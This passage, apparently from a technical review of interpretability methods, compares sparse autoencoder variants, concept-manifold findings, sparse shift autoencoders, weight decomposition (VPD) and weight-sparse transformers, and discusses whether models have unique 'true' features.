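*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of SAE assumes something about how a network arranges its concepts. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, the inputs that activate an atom all lie on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a network encodes temperature along a single direction, with cold at 1, mild at 2 and hot at 3. One atom can respond to cold alone or to hot alone, but any atom that responds to mild must also respond to at least one of the others. A TopK SAE keeps only the k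 most active atoms for each input, which allows more flexible boundaries, but it separates concepts by angle. It also gives every input the same number of active atoms, however many dimensions the input's concept occupies.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these limits on simulated clusters of points, each representing a concept. They scored atoms by F1, which is 1 if an atom is active for every point in its cluster and for no others. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU atoms scored 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 for a cluster that no straight line could separate. In a second experiment, five clusters occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 of 128 dimensions. The TopK SAE explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, whereas the other SAEs adjusted the number of active atoms.

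Their own design, SpaDE, avoids both limits. Each atom has a prototype, which is a point in activation space. The prototypes nearest to an activation share a total weight of 1. For example, at a scale setting of 1, squared distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 3 to three prototypes give the code (0.7, 0.3, 0). SpaDE's best atoms scored 1 on both two-dimensional clusters. They also identified parts of speech perfectly in a small transformer trained on an artificial English grammar. In DINOv2, SpaDE had the most selective atoms for ten classes of photograph.

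These tests suit SpaDE because clusters, parts of speech and image classes are mutually exclusive, but an SAE for a language model usually has to find several concepts in the same activation. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that SpaDE is the best choice in general.

### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts vary continuously, and a single direction may not be enough to represent them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that activations for the days of the week form a loop in Llama 3.1-8B, and those for colours form a curved surface. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses this geometry.

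Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways in which an SAE can represent such a shape:

- **Capture.** A small, fixed group of atoms spans the flat space that contains the shape, and their coefficients give the position on it.
- **Shattering.** Each atom covers its own stretch of the shape, and few are active together.
- **Dilution.** Many overlapping atoms cover the shape, and no small group is enough to reconstruct it.

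They proved that an idealised encoder captures a shape lying in k dimensions if k atoms span those dimensions, reconstruction is accurate and the dictionary's coherence is below 1/(2k − 1), the same limit as in the coherence test for unique codes. In a simulation with 48 known shapes, capture was best with about four active atoms and worsened with fewer or more.

The five kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on Llama mostly spread each shape across many more atoms than the shape had dimensions. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some atoms that tracked the last digit, becoming active once every ten years, and others that tracked the decade.

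Different runs can cover the same loop with different atoms, as they can for features that share a plane. A designer who expects such concepts should compare groups of atoms across runs, not only single atoms. Bhalla and colleagues found groups by estimating which atoms tend to be active together or to exclude one another, after allowing for how often each is active. This method recovered the groups for temperature and colour and revealed an unexpected one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They still consider it unreliable because atoms that respond to several concepts make the groups less distinct.

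### Training on differences between inputs

Pairs of texts can supply some of the missing information, much as pairs of images do for Ada-GVAE. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) train an autoencoder on the difference between a language model's activations for two texts. If activations are a linear function of concepts, h = Ac, then the difference is A(c′ − c), and any concept that is the same in both texts drops out. The sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) reconstructs these differences while keeping the average number of changed concepts below a limit.

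The method provably recovers the direction of every concept that varies within pairs, up to order and scale, under four main conditions:

1. The activations are a linear function of the concepts.
2. The directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent, so there cannot be more of them than dimensions.
3. For each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must, taken together, change all the others.
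4. The sizes of the changes vary continuously, although a weaker technical condition would also do.

The code must also have one coordinate per varying concept, and the limit must equal the true average number of changes.

For example, suppose that a third of the pairs differ only in language, a third only in the gender of the person described, and a third in both. The true code has an average of (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33 nonzero coordinates per pair. A code rotated by 45 degrees has two nonzero coordinates for nearly every pair, so limiting the average to 1.33 rules it out.

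The table gives MCC scores on Gemma-2-2B. The first row uses pairs of words that differ in one of two correlated concepts.

| Data | SSAE | Best other SAE | Linear probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated word concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The SSAE's large advantage on the word pairs shrinks on the four real data sets, where labelled probes do better. A designer who knows the concepts and has labels for them should therefore start with a probe.

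Joshi and colleagues suggest that any two texts could form a pair, but this may conflict with their second condition, because two random sentences can differ in almost every respect and the number of varying concepts could exceed the number of dimensions. Their experiments used benchmarks that came with contrasting pairs.

In a separate test, Mueller and colleagues also found that recovering a concept's direction did not ensure control without side effects. The SSAE's MCC held steady as two concepts became more correlated. But with weakly correlated concepts, its average selectivity was only 0.29 on Pythia-70M and 0.37 on Gemma, so the side effects of steering outweighed the intended effect.

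### Training on causal effect

A feature can track a concept while having almost no influence on the model's output. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a simple English grammar. One SAE feature was active only on adjectives, but setting it to values across its whole range barely changed the sentences the model generated.

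They then changed the training, borrowing an idea from temporal methods for images such as SlowVAE. They assumed that tokens in the same sequence share some factors, and paired each token with the one in its sequence that had the most similar code. Let l₁ and l₂ be the two codes, and let g be the rest of the computation, from code to output. The new loss term is the mean squared difference between

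g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) and λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂),

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The term is small if moving the code halfway towards another token's code also moves the output halfway.

With this term, raising the adjective feature changed the generated sentences as predicted, but the method found such features only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, and none in the bracket and arithmetic models. Menon and colleagues explain that the term favours features with a nearly linear effect on the output. In their grammar, the words that can follow an adjective, verb or adverb do not depend on the rest of the sentence, so predicting them does not require attention, which is highly nonlinear.

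There is no identifiability theorem for this method. The new term encourages simple effects but does not by itself require any effect, since it is zero for a feature that has none. Strong interventions also made many sentences ungrammatical, so a designer who trains for an intended effect still has to measure the side effects.

### Features of the activations or of the model

Menon and colleagues' adjective feature is an example of a more general problem. *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, an essay from Apollo Research, argues that decomposing one layer's activations in isolation tends to find features of the activations rather than features of the model. The first kind describes patterns in the activations, while the model's later computations use the second kind.

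One of the essay's examples is a layer whose ten neurons together approximate x². The next layer uses only one weighted combination of them. The other nine directions also vary with x, so an SAE may find features there that the model never uses. The activations alone do not show which direction matters, but the gradient of the output does, because it points along the next layer's weights.

In another example, a layer represents red and blue squares and circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. As in Till's example, sparsity favours combinations, so an SAE with four atoms will learn one for each combination, such as "red square". Another model might have the same activations but use the four combinations, so no method that examines only this layer's activations could distinguish the two models.

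Readers of the essay raised several objections:

- **Interventions can filter out unused features.** Researchers can change a feature and check whether the output responds. The essay's authors replied that this gives some evidence, but does not distinguish a true feature from one that merely points in a similar direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* adds that an intervention can have the intended effect and still mislead researchers about the mechanism.
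- **A different breakdown can still be a good translation.** If later layers read only colour, then "red square" and "red circle" will affect them equally, and a researcher can notice this. The authors replied that the same defence would apply to individual neurons, which contain all the information with no reconstruction error.
- **Weights alone have no meaning.** Nobody can tell whether a classifier is safe without knowing what kinds of input it separates, so some study of the data is unavoidable.

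The second objection is reasonable for a small, complete set of combinations. But ten colours and ten shapes would need 100 atoms instead of 20, and a combination missing from the SAE's training data would have no atom. The essay shows that one layer's activations can be insufficient, but not how often this misleads researchers.

### Decomposing the weights

One response is to decompose the weights, since they determine what the model computes. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) looks for components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to a complete language model with 67 million parameters. Its method, VPD, splits each weight matrix into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction.

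For every input, a second network gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1. Training then sets the strength of the piece to

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays fully on, and one with importance 0 can have any strength. VPD searches for the values of r that do the most damage, and trains the pieces so that the output stays nearly the same anyway. On average, 205 pieces were important for each token.

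This requirement discourages feature splitting. If VPD divided one mechanism into several narrow copies and marked only one as important, switching the others back on would make the layer's output too large. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, which replace a layer's computation with a sparse dictionary, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary's size. The stable count is encouraging, but separate runs might still find different pieces.

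The decomposition is also far from exact. Keeping only the pieces with nonzero importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after 12 per cent of its training. A 20-step search for damaging values of r produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original output, and a 160-step search produced one of 25. VPD gave a better balance of sparsity and accuracy than transcoders trained in the usual way, but this advantage disappeared when both had the same training objective.

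### Do true features exist?

Researchers who look for the model's own features assume that such features exist. Bushnaq and colleagues call their components candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but note that this assumes real networks have such mechanisms. Peng and colleagues prove that the set of features is unique under certain conditions, while Leask and colleagues doubt that SAEs find a unique set.

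The dispute is partly about definitions. In a discussion of the essay *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, one participant defines a feature as a linear direction in activation space with a specific function in the model. Under that definition, a mechanism that is hard to express in such directions would count against the hypothesis. The loop of weekdays is a borderline case, because two directions can describe it but neither has to mean anything by itself.

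Others think a useful decomposition is enough. One critic of the Apollo essay argued that a model "thinks in its own language" and that researchers only need to translate that language. On this view, several translations could be equally good, just as the resistor circuit has several adequate descriptions.

How much uniqueness matters depends on the claim the features must support. A monitor for one known concept needs only a direction that detects it reliably, and a researcher can test that direction against a probe. Uniqueness matters more for a claim that a model has no feature for some dangerous behaviour. If another dictionary fits equally well and contains such a feature, its absence from the first dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

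### An audit of weight-sparse transformers

The same considerations apply to networks trained to be interpretable from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes OpenAI language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero.

Like the sparse-dependence assumption for mixing functions, zero weights favour particular axes because rotating the coordinates would require more connections, but they do not determine what each neuron represents.

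For each of several simple tasks, the researchers pruned the sparse model to find a minimal circuit, the smallest part that could still do the task. Removing only this circuit severely impaired performance, so the model had no adequate backup. But a model trained from another seed could have an equally small and necessary circuit that works differently. Testing whether the features recur would require training several sparse models from different seeds, pruning each for the same task and comparing the circuits.

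Training a model to predict text needs no human labels, but pruning it to find the circuit for a task requires examples with known answers. The researchers also chose the tasks, so a behaviour that nobody has turned into a task gets no circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reduces this dependence on chosen tasks and known answers by looking for explanations of single weights. It finds them for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense ones.

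The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models with a similar pretraining loss. The similar loss makes this a fair comparison of the two kinds of network, but the dense models were pruned without being decomposed first. Decomposing them into SAE features or VPD pieces before pruning would give a harder baseline.

The researchers also trained sparse models together with "bridges", linear maps that convert activations between a sparse model and an existing dense one. A further test would be to change a feature in the sparse model, use a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, and check whether the dense model's behaviour changes as expected from the sparse circuit.
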